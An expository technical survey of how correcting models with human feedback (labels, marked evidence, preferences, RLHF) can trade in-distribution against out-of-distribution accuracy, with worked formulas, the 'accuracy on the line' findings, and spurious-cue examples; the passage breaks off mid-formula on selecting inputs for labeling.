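# Trade-offs between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy when models are corrected with human feedback

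## Correcting a model and measuring it on familiar and shifted inputs

People correct a machine-learning model by labeling the cases it got wrong, marking the evidence it should have used, writing a better answer, or picking the better of two answers. Developers then train the model on this feedback. The training tends to help on inputs like the ones people reviewed. On unfamiliar inputs, it may do nothing or make the model worse, though occasionally it helps more there than on familiar ones. Researchers therefore test corrected models on both kinds of input.

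In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) trained models to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. They used IMDb reviews in which annotators had labeled each review and marked the phrases that revealed its verdict, such as "horrible" or "worst film since Johnny English". They trained one model on the labels alone and another on the labels and marks together, then tested both on film reviews kept out of training and on Yelp restaurant reviews, Amazon product reviews and tweets. The task is the same for every source, but the vocabulary differs. Restaurant reviews don't discuss acting, for example, and "unpredictable" is praise for a plot but a criticism of a kitchen. Tests on film reviews alone therefore cannot show whether the marks taught the model about sentiment in general or only about films.

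### Two accuracies

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the two scores as expected losses over two distributions:

L_id(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P_id

L_ood(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P_ood

Here f is the model, x is an input, y is the correct output, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between f(x) and y. P_id is the distribution that supplied the training examples, and P_ood is some other distribution. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, each L is an error rate and 1 − L is an accuracy, called in-distribution (ID) accuracy for P_id and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy for P_ood. Both are measured on examples the model did not train on.

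A correction replaces f with a new model f′, which can change both ID and OOD accuracy. The definitions allow either accuracy to rise or fall regardless of how the other changes. A trade-off, in the strict sense, occurs when one rises and the other falls.

Researchers can't compute the expectations exactly, so they average over a finite test set. Katakkar and colleagues held out 300 film reviews for testing. For a classifier with 90% accuracy, the standard error on 300 reviews is about 1.7 percentage points, so a change of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

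### What can shift

The joint probability of an input and its label is the product of p(x), how often the input occurs, and p(y|x), how likely the label is for that input. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, classify shifts by which factor changes. In a *covariate shift*, p(x) changes but p(y|x) doesn't. Moving from film reviews to restaurant reviews is mostly a covariate shift, because the topics and words change but "the worst evening of my life" is still negative.

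Or the new data may contain classes that the training data lacked. Suppose some of the texts are questions about opening hours, and the model knows only "positive" and "negative". Then no available answer is right, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, concludes that the model should not predict at all. Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, treat the inputs that a deployed model meets as a mixture:

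P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic

The weight π_c is the share of inputs with covariate shift, and π_s is the share from new classes ("semantic" shift). The annotators give each selected input either a known label or "none of these". The inputs with known labels are used to train the classifier, and the "none of these" inputs are used to train a separate detector to flag such cases. Ordinary OOD accuracy measures only the classifier's performance.

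In a third kind of shift, every group in the test data also appears in the training data, but in a different proportion. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give each domain d its own distribution P_d and write the training data as a weighted sum, Σ q_d P_d. A *subpopulation shift* changes the weights q_d but not the distributions P_d. For example, a film-review classifier might be trained on long essays and a few one-line reviews, then used on a site where nearly every review is one line long. Koh and colleagues distinguish this from shifts where the test domains are entirely absent from training, but they acknowledge that the distinction isn't always clear. In their satellite-image task, the test set covers new years but the same regions. A domain can also be so rare in the training data that it is effectively absent.

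Correcting a model is also awkward when the right label for the same input changes between settings. Hupkes and colleagues give the example "it doesn't run", which is negative in a software review but positive in a mascara review. If a person labels it negative for software, that label is wrong for mascara. Telling the model which setting it is in removes the contradiction, because the inputs then differ.

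Papers name these shifts inconsistently, so the formulas are a safer guide than the terms. Hupkes and colleagues call the mascara case *label shift* and note that others call it *concept shift*. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, uses "concept shift" for the arrival of new classes, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* applies the word "label" to new classes too.

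#### How far, and from what

Distribution shift also varies in degree. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum essay by a researcher who once helped train networks to recognize forks, illustrates this with forks. A training-set fork photographed from a held-out angle involves no shift. A new fork of similar design is technically OOD, but only slightly. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table against the light, is far OOD. A network trained on forks with three and five tines, then tested on one with four, has training examples on either side of the test input but none close to it on the dimension that matters. The essay's most extreme example is training a model as a chatbot and then trusting it to run the world. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly criticizes the yes-or-no label, because risks and remedies differ even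 among shifts of one type.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measure the distance between test and training prompts by converting them to vectors and comparing their similarity. This measure misses some shifts. For example, one of their OOD test sets contains multi-step instructions that differ from the training prompts in difficulty, not wording.

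Whether an input counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the reference distribution. A modern language model is trained in several stages, and for each experiment Hupkes and colleagues ask which two datasets the shift lies between: the pretraining text, the fine-tuning data or the test data. Suppose developers correct the film-review classifier with a batch of human-labeled restaurant reviews. Restaurant reviews are now in-distribution (ID) relative to the correction data and OOD relative to the original training data, while film reviews are the reverse. If accuracy on film reviews then falls, that is an ID loss relative to the original training data and an OOD loss relative to the correction data. A large language model's pretraining text, much of it scraped from the web, very likely included both kinds of review.

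Researchers often don't check how their test data relates to the training data. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers on generalization in language processing and used the category "assumed shift" for studies that hadn't checked. Some researchers could not have checked, because the model's developer had not released the training data. The share of such studies had been growing.

### What people supply

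*Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of human feedback for text-generating models by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, treats feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a person's response to them. The form of that response determines how it can be used in training. The table adds the two forms that matter most for classifiers, marked evidence and edited examples.

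| Form | Example | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Negative", for a review that the model called positive | The labeled review joins the training set under the usual classification loss |
| Marked evidence | "Horrible", underlined in a review | An extra term in the loss penalizes the model for picking out words that the person did not mark |
| Edited example | A negative review with a few words changed so that it becomes positive | The edited review joins the training set with its new label; an edited answer becomes a new target to reproduce |
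| Written criticism | "This summary leaves out the main objection" | The model rewrites its answer using the criticism, then trains on a chosen rewrite; or it learns to predict the criticism itself |
| Demonstration | A summary that a person wrote | The model trains to reproduce it, word by word |
| Preference | "Summary A is better than summary B" | A second model learns to predict such choices, and its scores steer further training |

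Katakkar and colleagues use marked evidence in two ways. In the first, a single network both classifies the review and tags each word as evidence or not. In the second, one component learns to extract the evidence and a separate classifier judges the review from the extracted words alone, so a word that the extractor drops cannot influence the classification.

Training on demonstrations goes by the name supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preferences take a longer route. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, follow the usual recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start from an SFT model. They train a *reward model* on pairs of answers in which a person has chosen one, so that it gives any answer a single score. Then they let the SFT model write answers of its own and adjust it to raise this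 quantity:

R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(π_RL(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x))

RM is the reward model's score for answer y to input x. The KL term measures how far the new model's distribution over answers has drifted from the SFT model's, and β, which they set to 0.05, determines how heavily that drift is penalized. Some other methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization trains on the pairs themselves and widens the margin between the chosen and the rejected answer.

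A reward model also has a reference distribution, the preference data it learned from. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) describes how a language model's answers can drift away from anything in that data as the model changes during training, leaving the reward model to score kinds of answers that no person ever compared. Benchmarks that test finished reward models without controlling their training data cannot measure how well they handle this shift.

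Each form of feedback also has drawbacks. Fernandes and colleagues point out that it is hard to score a complicated answer consistently with a single number. Training only on answers that people approved discards what the model could have learned from the rejected ones. Annotators also disagree, and treating their feedback as a single function hides that disagreement.

### Scoring a model that writes

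A summary can seldom be marked simply right or wrong, as a sentiment label can, so for written answers researchers mostly replace accuracy with a *win rate*. A judge sees the prompt, the model's answer and a reference answer, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer. Janiak and colleagues count ties in the model's favor and call the result a win–tie rate.

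The judge is often another model. Kirk and colleagues use GPT-4 in place of human annotators, whose comparisons are expensive and noisy. They train a summarizer on Reddit posts and test it on other Reddit posts (ID) and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (OOD), with human-written summaries as the reference in both. In their instruction-following task, people supplied the preferences, but an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote both the demonstrations and the reference answers, so one AI model judges the answers against another's work. Janiak and colleagues use a judge about ten times the size of the models it grades. To check it, they had expert annotators grade 1,920 answers by the same criteria and measured agreement separately for each criterion. Measuring each one separately is the right approach because a judge that reliably detects dangerous answers may still be poor at detecting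 padded ones.

Unlike accuracy, a win rate depends on how hard the reference answers are to beat. If the reference summaries for news articles are worse than those for Reddit posts, a model can have a higher win rate on the articles without summarizing them any better. Comparing two versions of a model directly on the same prompts avoids this problem.

Developers measure behavior that a model should avoid by its *violation rate*, the share of answers that break a stated rule. They write the rules down and ask people, or a judge model, whether each answer breaks one. Janiak and colleagues count both answering a harmful request (false acceptance) and refusing a harmless one (false rejection). Both counts are needed because a model that refuses every request makes no false acceptances.

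### The worst group and the gap

All of these scores are averages over a test set, so they weight each kind of input by how often it occurs there. Examining the kinds separately requires specifying them, and Hupkes and colleagues concede that even "domain", the field's usual word, has no precise definition. *Regime* is a looser term for any recognizable kind of input or situation, such as a topic, a group of users or a mode of use, inside or outside the training distribution.

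*Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy in the regime where the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define it through the loss, as a maximum over groups g:

R(θ) = max_g E[ℓ(θ; (x, y))], with (x, y) drawn from P_g

Here θ stands for the model. One of their tasks is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, and the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. Of 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. Under any subpopulation shift among these groups, accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below worst-group accuracy. This guarantee doesn't cover groups that nobody listed. Worst-group accuracy is also less reliable when there are many small groups, because the lowest of several thousand noisy scores is largely due to chance. For Amazon reviews, where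 each reviewer is a group, Koh and colleagues report the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile instead.

The *generalization gap* is the ID score minus the OOD score, as in Kirk and colleagues. A smaller gap means that performance drops less under shift. But for a violation rate, where lower is better, a model that does worse out of distribution has a negative gap. Sagawa and colleagues use the same phrase for the difference between a model's loss on new examples and its loss on training examples from the same distribution.

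Reports of the gap between ID and OOD accuracy should include both scores, because a small gap doesn't by itself mean a model is good. A model that scores 60% on both test sets has no gap, but most people would prefer one that scores 90% ID and 80% OOD. A correction can even close the gap by lowering ID accuracy.

The gap can also be misleading when the shifted inputs are harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of finding wheat heads in photographs, with European fields for training and North American fields for testing. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to pick out, so a model might do worse in one region even if it had trained there. Their remedy is to train one model on the original source and another on a mixture that includes some of the new source, then test both on the same images from the new source. Where the second model does better, the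 difference is the accuracy lost to the shift. Any remaining gap may be due to the difficulty of the images.

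## Why a correction can raise one accuracy and lower the other

A correction turns some of a model's wrong answers into right ones and some of its right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy changes by the difference between the two, which depends on how many wrong and right answers the model started with. The same correction can therefore lower accuracy on a test set where the model was nearly perfect and raise it on one where the model was poor.

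### Repairs and breakages

Let a be the model's accuracy before the correction. The *repair rate* r is the share of formerly wrong answers that the correction makes right. The *breakage rate* d is the share of formerly right answers that it makes wrong. Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the test set and right answers make up a, so

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ad

Suppose a correction fixes 40% of a model's errors and breaks 3% of its right answers, both in and out of distribution. If the model's in-distribution accuracy is 95%, the fixes add 2 points (0.05 × 0.40) and the new errors subtract 2.85 (0.95 × 0.03), so accuracy falls by 0.85 points. If its out-of-distribution accuracy is 60%, the fixes add 16 points and the new errors subtract 1.8, so accuracy rises by 14.2 points.

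The errors a correction repairs and the right answers it breaks cancel out when the model's original accuracy, a, equals r/(r + d), where r is the share of errors repaired and d is the share of right answers broken. That break-even point is 93% here. Above it, the correction lowers accuracy, which is why nearly perfect models are hard to correct. At 99% accuracy, a correction that repairs 40% of errors must break fewer than about 0.4% of right answers to raise accuracy.

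Real corrections seldom have the same rates on all inputs, and they usually repair a larger share of errors on inputs like the ones people reviewed. Suppose the rates are r = 0.60 and d = 0.01 on familiar inputs, and r = 0.05 and d = 0.10 on unfamiliar ones. ID accuracy then rises by about 2 points and OOD accuracy falls by 4. The identity holds in every case, but to find the rates, researchers have to run the old and new models on the same examples and count the errors repaired and the right answers broken. Comparing the two models' accuracies isn't enough, because a correction to a model with 90% accuracy that repairs 27% of errors and breaks 3% of right answers leaves accuracy unchanged, even though more than 5% of answers have switched between right and wrong.

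The same accounting applies when the feedback comes from an AI model and the model that receives it is not trained. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), an AI critic watched other models carry out multi-step tasks. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the last action or added a warning. In a 50-task pilot on simulated household chores, one model failed about 89% of the time without the critic. Intervening rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes. By the identity, this should raise the success rate by 4 or 5 points, because there were so few successes to ruin. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

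Another model, MiniMax-M2.1, started at 64% on questions that require combining several facts, and the interventions cut its score to between 35% and 39%. On the household chores, it started at 16% and stayed within one percentage point of that. The critic scored 0.94 at ranking failures above successes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so predicting failures accurately evidently doesn't guarantee that intervening will help.

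### Two cues in conflict

Repair and breakage rates depend on which features the model relied on before and after the correction. A *spurious cue* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in other data. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the example of cows photographed on pasture and camels on desert sand. A model trained on such pictures could learn to label any animal on green grass as a cow.

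Suppose the background gives the right answer for 95% of ID photographs but only 20% of OOD ones, where most of the cows stand on sand. The animal's shape, often blurred or half hidden, gives the right answer 80% of the time in both. Take a model that follows the shape on a share q of inputs, picked without regard to which cue is right, and the background on the rest. Its accuracies in percent are

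ID: 95(1 − q) + 80q = 95 − 15q

OOD: 20(1 − q) + 80q = 20 + 60q

At q = 0, the model has 95% ID accuracy and 20% OOD accuracy. At q = 1, both are 80%. Moving from q = 0 to q = 1 therefore raises OOD accuracy by four points for each point of ID accuracy lost.

People who mark the animal, rather than the grass, as the evidence are trying to raise q. If the two cues err independently, raising q from 0 to 1 corrects 80% of the errors but makes 20% of the correct answers wrong on both test sets. Because the starting accuracies differ, in-distribution accuracy falls 15 points, from 95% to 80%, while out-of-distribution accuracy rises 60 points, from 20% to 80%.

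Ordinary training pushes q the other way because it rewards accuracy on the training distribution. When the two cues disagree on an ID photograph, the background is right about 83% of the time, so no way of combining them is more accurate than always following the background. When they disagree on an OOD photograph, the shape is right about 94% of the time.

Let s be the sound cue's accuracy, and let b and c be the spurious cue's accuracy in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Raising q changes ID accuracy by (s − b)q and OOD accuracy by (s − c)q, so one rises and the other falls only if s lies between c and b. In the example, the shape might be right 97% of the time with sharper photographs, and the same correction would then raise both accuracies.

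*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for linear regression. In its setting, the sound features relate to the target in the same way in ID and OOD data, while each spurious feature is a copy of the target plus noise whose size differs between the two. Adding another spurious feature to the regression lowers its ID loss but raises its OOD loss if the size of the noise changes enough.

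An example with one feature shows why. Let the target y have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the feature be x = y + noise, where the noise has variance v. Without the feature, the best prediction is always 0 and the average squared error is 1. With it, least squares on the ID data gives x the weight w = 1/(1 + v_ID), and the loss on any data is (1 − w)² + w²v. If v_ID = 0.25, then w = 0.8 and the ID loss falls to 0.2. With the same weight, the feature makes predictions worse on new data if the noise variance there exceeds 1.5. At a noise variance of 4, for example, the loss is 2.6.

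### Accuracy on the line

In practice, models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too, which suggests that conflicts like these do not dominate. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On most of their datasets, the points lie close to a rising straight line. This pattern is now called "accuracy on the line" after the paper.

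The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy has little room to rise near 100%, so Miller and colleagues apply the *probit* transform, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, to each accuracy. It maps 50% to 0, about 84% to 1 and about 98% to 2. In the table below, R² is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | OOD test data | R² | Models |
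|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the dataset | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of its test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
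| Animal photographs from automatic cameras | Photographs from other cameras | 0.881 pretrained, 0.536 from scratch | 66 and 63 |

On CIFAR-10, changing model size, training length or the number of training examples moved models along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. This suggests that correcting a model with more labeled examples from the original source should raise both accuracies.

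Miller and colleagues explain the lines with a simple model. Two classes of points are centered at +μ and −μ, with spread σ. In the shifted data, the means are αμ plus a displacement in a random direction, and the spread is γσ. For a linear classifier, the transformed OOD accuracy is then close to α/γ times the transformed ID accuracy. The random displacement has little effect in high dimensions because it is almost perpendicular to whatever direction the classifier uses. If α/γ = 0.7, a model with 84% ID accuracy should have about 76% OOD accuracy, and one with 98% should have about 92%.

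That argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. When Miller and colleagues let an adversary who knows the models choose the direction of the shift, the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can become far from linear. The shift between grass and sand is also related to what the models learned, because it changes the background, which every model learned to use.

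Some real shifts also depart from the linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. In Camelyon17, a model decides whether a patch of tissue contains tumor, and the OOD patches come from a hospital not seen in training, with different staining and imaging practices. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. On CIFAR-10 photographs with random noise added to each pixel, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, as the simple model predicts.

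#### Height above the line

Because OOD accuracy usually rises with ID accuracy, a higher OOD score may reflect nothing more than a better model overall. *Effective robustness* removes that part. It is the model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy:

effective robustness = acc_ood(f) − L(acc_id(f))

Here L is the line fitted to models trained only on the ID data, converted back to ordinary accuracies. Models that classified CIFAR-10 photographs after training only on ImageNet lay above the line. Fine-tuning ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 moved them onto it, with higher accuracy on both test sets than models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness during fine-tuning.

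A correction can raise both accuracies and still lower effective robustness. Suppose a model on the line with slope 0.7 has 84% ID and 76% OOD accuracy. If a correction brings it to 90% and 78%, both scores rise, but the line predicts 81.5% OOD at 90% ID, so the corrected model is 3.5 points below the line. Someone choosing between the two models for deployment would still take the corrected one, but the result would disappoint someone studying whether the correction taught the model anything that carries over to new inputs.

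### Inverse patterns

Teney and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had missed cases where out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy falls as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rises. They went back to the Camelyon17 dataset, using ten networks that its creators had trained from different random seeds. They froze each network except its last layer, a linear classifier, and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 models. The retraining seeds made little difference, but across epochs, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy in nearly all ten networks. The range of ID accuracies was narrow, and in some networks the trend is visible only on a magnified plot.

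To cover more ground, they repeated the retraining with 24 classifiers at a time and a loss that discourages the classifiers from resembling one another:

L = L_classification + λ Σ_x Σ_{i<j} ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h)

Here h is the frozen network's representation of image x, g_i is the i-th classifier's score for its chosen class, and the gradient ∇g_i shows which features of h that score is most sensitive to. The product is large when two classifiers are sensitive to the same features, so minimizing the sum makes them sensitive to different ones. Training with λ = 10 produced another 24,000 models with a much wider range of accuracies. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy to a peak, and the downward slope was now obvious as ID accuracy kept rising.

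They then tried five more datasets with standard training methods and reported inverse patterns, "to different extent", on four. The trade-off is clear when classifying abstracts of scientific papers from a later period, and in the waterbirds task, where the link between bird and background is reversed between training and test data. With toxic internet comments, it depends on the training method. In yearbook portraits from different decades, the relation is mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. Hospital readmission is the exception, with a mostly positive relation throughout. Waterbirds is synthetic, so it is weak evidence about shifts that occur naturally.

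Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the trade-off because they sampled too narrow a set of models. Those studies compared different architectures, which often learn similar features, after a fixed amount of training, and pooled networks whose overall accuracy levels differ. When Teney and colleagues restricted their own data to models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse relationship between ID and OOD accuracy disappeared. The plot showed a vertical band instead, as in a large earlier study that had reported no trade-offs. Choosing checkpoints by ID accuracy also hides the trade-off, because it discards models with higher OOD but lower ID accuracy.

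This explanation is persuasive for Camelyon17, but it can't account for every rising line, because Miller and colleagues tested networks after every epoch on CIFAR-10 and still found them on the line. They didn't train models to differ from one another, so there could be an inverse region that ordinary training never reaches. Teney and colleagues concede that they can't say how common inverse patterns are.

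### Underspecification and misspecification

*Underspecification* means that many models do equally well in-distribution (ID) but differently out-of-distribution (OOD). On a plot with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, these models form a vertical band. Teney and colleagues use *misspecification* to mean that the models with the best ID accuracy do not have the best OOD accuracy, so the points slope downward.

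Both underspecification and misspecification can occur in the cow-and-camel example. If the background were right in 80% of the training photographs, the same as the shape, ID accuracy would be 80% for every q, while OOD accuracy would still range from 20% to 80%. The model is then underspecified because both cues predict the labels equally well, and chance determines which one it uses. A person who points at the animal supplies the missing information without lowering ID accuracy. When the background is right 95% of the time, the problem is misspecified. The background predicts the training labels better than the shape does but is the wrong cue for the new setting, so pointing at the animal works against the training objective. If the model has only these two cues, a successful correction has to lower ID accuracy.

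ID accuracy may drop after a correction because the model has stopped using a pattern that worked only on familiar inputs, or because the correction did damage. The drop alone doesn't prove that the correction failed, and OOD accuracy helps to tell the two cases apart.

Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Small shifts leave most cues intact, so ID and OOD accuracy rise together. Larger shifts make more cues spurious, which leads first to underspecification and then to misspecification. Under extreme shifts, little of what the model learned is useful. They call this ordering informal, and the kind of shift surely matters too. A change of background would ruin the accuracy of a model that relies on background but hardly affect one that relies on shape.

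### Newer tests of the line

Several studies since 2025 have asked how reassuring the rising line is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious cues, and show that the line disappears when these conditions hold. "Misspecified" here describes a test set, not a training objective. They then audit the leading OOD datasets, find that most still show the line, and conclude that these datasets don't contain the harmful shifts they are supposed to test for. A skeptic could answer that if natural data so rarely contain such shifts, spurious cues are a minor problem.

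Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the strongest reply to the skeptic in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one got right. They then used an optimizer to search for a subset of those examples on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. To make sure the subset wasn't just fitted to one batch of models, they measured the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset using models that weren't part of the search.

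For chest X-rays, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 over the whole out-of-distribution set, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total. In other datasets, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower covered about half of the internet comments and a quarter of the wildlife photographs, but only 6% of the sketches. On random subsets, the correlation stayed positive. On the examples that models most often got wrong, it was near zero, so the subsets with negative correlations are not just the hard cases.

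Mislabeled examples could also produce an inverse correlation, because a better model gives the true answer more often, and that counts as an error when the label is wrong. The check on frequently missed examples doesn't fully rule this out. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain three-quarters of an X-ray collection, but they could explain 250 sketches. The evidence that the X-ray subset is medically meaningful is also modest, because a category of pleural conditions appears in 68% of it, compared with 61% of the full set.

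Wrong labels in the *training* data are a separate danger. *Accuracy on the wrong line* proves that, for linear classifiers, noisy data combined with irrelevant features can produce a large OOD error, and reports that the two together can make the relation between ID and OOD accuracy negative. Larger datasets don't fix this and may make it worse. Human corrections contain mistakes too, so a large batch of careless corrections could lower accuracy on unfamiliar inputs more than the ID score suggests.

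A model may also have higher OOD accuracy than its ID accuracy would predict on one test set but not on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested many checkpoints on seven others. For each checkpoint, they predicted OOD accuracy from ID accuracy and subtracted the prediction from the actual OOD accuracy. This difference is close to effective robustness within a single training run. They then measured how these differences correlated between pairs of test sets. Some pairs were positively correlated in one model and negatively in another, with no trend by model size or training data.

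The raw scores differ just as widely. The largest OPT model, trained on the SNLI dataset, scored 86.0% on one OOD test set and 49.7% on another, where guessing scores 50%. The study covers only one task, and its tests of whether the pretraining data included the OOD data were mostly inconclusive. Still, a correction that looks robust on one OOD test set may not be robust on another.

### When a trade-off is forced

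A trade-off is unavoidable when, with the available information, any model that does better on one test set must do worse on the other. In the cow-and-camel example, this holds only if the model has just two cues, background and shape, and can't tell which setting it is in. If something in the photograph reveals the setting, the model can follow the background in familiar places, scoring 95%, and the shape elsewhere, scoring 80%. A more reliable view of the animal would also remove the trade-off.

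Most of the measured trade-offs don't meet this standard. On Camelyon17, methods that build in extra knowledge of the task beat both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy that Teney and colleagues obtained, so the downward slope in their plots comes from those networks and how they were trained, not from the problem itself. On the same toxic comments with the same shift, retraining only the last layer produced a minimal trade-off, while fine-tuning the whole network produced a pronounced one. One possible reason is that fine-tuning the whole network distorts pretrained features, as Kumar and colleagues describe.

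More data from the same distribution, however much, won't remove a trade-off that comes from a spurious cue, because the cue predicts just as well in the additional examples. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can learn such a cue from preferences. People may choose longer answers more often, so that length itself predicts the winner. Or longer answers may tend to be more correct, so that the model gives length credit that belongs to correctness.

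One remedy is to add *ties*, pairs of answers equal in quality that differ only in the spurious feature, with each answer marked as the winner half the time. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. Otherwise it pushes the two scores together, more strongly the further apart they are, up to a limit. The rest of the training objective opposes this change, and when several spurious features interact, a badly chosen tie can even increase the model's overall reliance on them. Someone also has to decide which features are spurious. If users do want longer answers, using ties to train a model to ignore length would remove a preference it was right to learn.

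*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a trade-off in models that answer questions about images, though it is harder to tell whether this trade-off is unavoidable. The researchers fine-tuned two such models on mixtures of ordinary questions and questions that involve spurious cues, raising the share of spurious-cue questions from 0% to 100%. Accuracy rose on types of spurious cue that were absent from training and fell on ordinary questions. The researchers suspect that the models learned new shortcuts. But each spurious-cue question replaced an ordinary one, so the models may have just had less practice on ordinary questions. Adding spurious-cue questions without removing ordinary ones would distinguish between the two explanations.

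## Adding human labels where the model fails

The most direct correction is to have people label inputs that the model gets wrong and add them to its training data. This leaves the loss function alone but changes how much each kind of input counts in the average that training minimizes. With n original examples and m new ones,

training loss = (1 − w) L_original + w L_new, where w = m/(n + m)

L_original and L_new are the average losses on the original and new examples, and w is a *mixture weight*. Developers can also raise w without collecting more labels, by showing the model the new examples more often or by scaling up the loss on them.

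### How the weight moves the best model

In the cow-and-camel example, a model that follows the animal's shape on a share q of photographs has an accuracy, in percent, of 95 − 15q in the familiar setting and 20 + 60q in the new one. On a training set that mixes the two, its accuracy is

(1 − w)(95 − 15q) + w(20 + 60q) = 95 − 75w + (75w − 15)q

The factor in front of q is negative when w is below 0.2 and positive when w is above it. The best model therefore relies only on the background until new photographs make up a fifth of the training set, and only on the shape after that. With 10,000 original photographs, the first 2,500 new labels would not change the best model. Beyond that point, its ID accuracy is 15 points lower and its OOD accuracy is 60 points higher. A real network usually shifts more gradually, because it minimizes a smooth loss and can weigh the cues differently in each image.

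If the shape were right 97% of the time, the two accuracies would be 95 + 2q and 20 + 77q. Both rise with q, so q = 1 is best at every w, and adding the new labels does not lower in-distribution accuracy. The same holds whenever a single model minimizes both losses, because that model also minimizes any weighted sum of them.

A model can also be too simple to fit both sources. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, study a classifier that separates two classes of points on a line with one threshold. The best threshold is 0 for familiar data and Δ for shifted data. A classifier trained on the pooled data puts its threshold at wΔ on average. If each class has a spread of 1, the expected squared distance from the best threshold for familiar data is

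(wΔ)² + 1/(n + m)

The first term is bias from the shifted examples, and the second is sampling noise, which any extra example reduces. A few shifted examples can therefore improve a model even on familiar inputs, but many make it worse. With 10 familiar examples and Δ = 0.5, the error on familiar inputs is 0.100. Adding two shifted examples lowers it to 0.090, but adding ten raises it to about 0.113, and adding thirty raises it to 0.166.

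De Silva and colleagues found the same dip and rise in error when they trained neural networks to tell birds from cats and added rotated photographs to a small set of upright ones. The effect faded as the number of upright photographs grew. When they added ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10, which is a milder shift, the error on CIFAR-10 fell steadily. Weighting the two sources separately prevented the later rise, but this requires knowing which examples are shifted, as developers who add a batch of corrections usually do.

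### Choosing what people label

Bai and colleagues start with a classifier that was trained on familiar images and receives an unlabeled mixture of images in deployment. People can label only k images from that mixture, so the method has to choose which ones.

For each unlabeled image, it treats the classifier's own prediction as the true label and computes the gradient of the loss, a vector describing how training on that image would change the model. It subtracts ∇̄, the average gradient on the labeled familiar images. It then finds the direction v along which these differences are largest overall, and gives image i the score

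τ_i = ⟨∇ℓ_i − ∇̄, v⟩²

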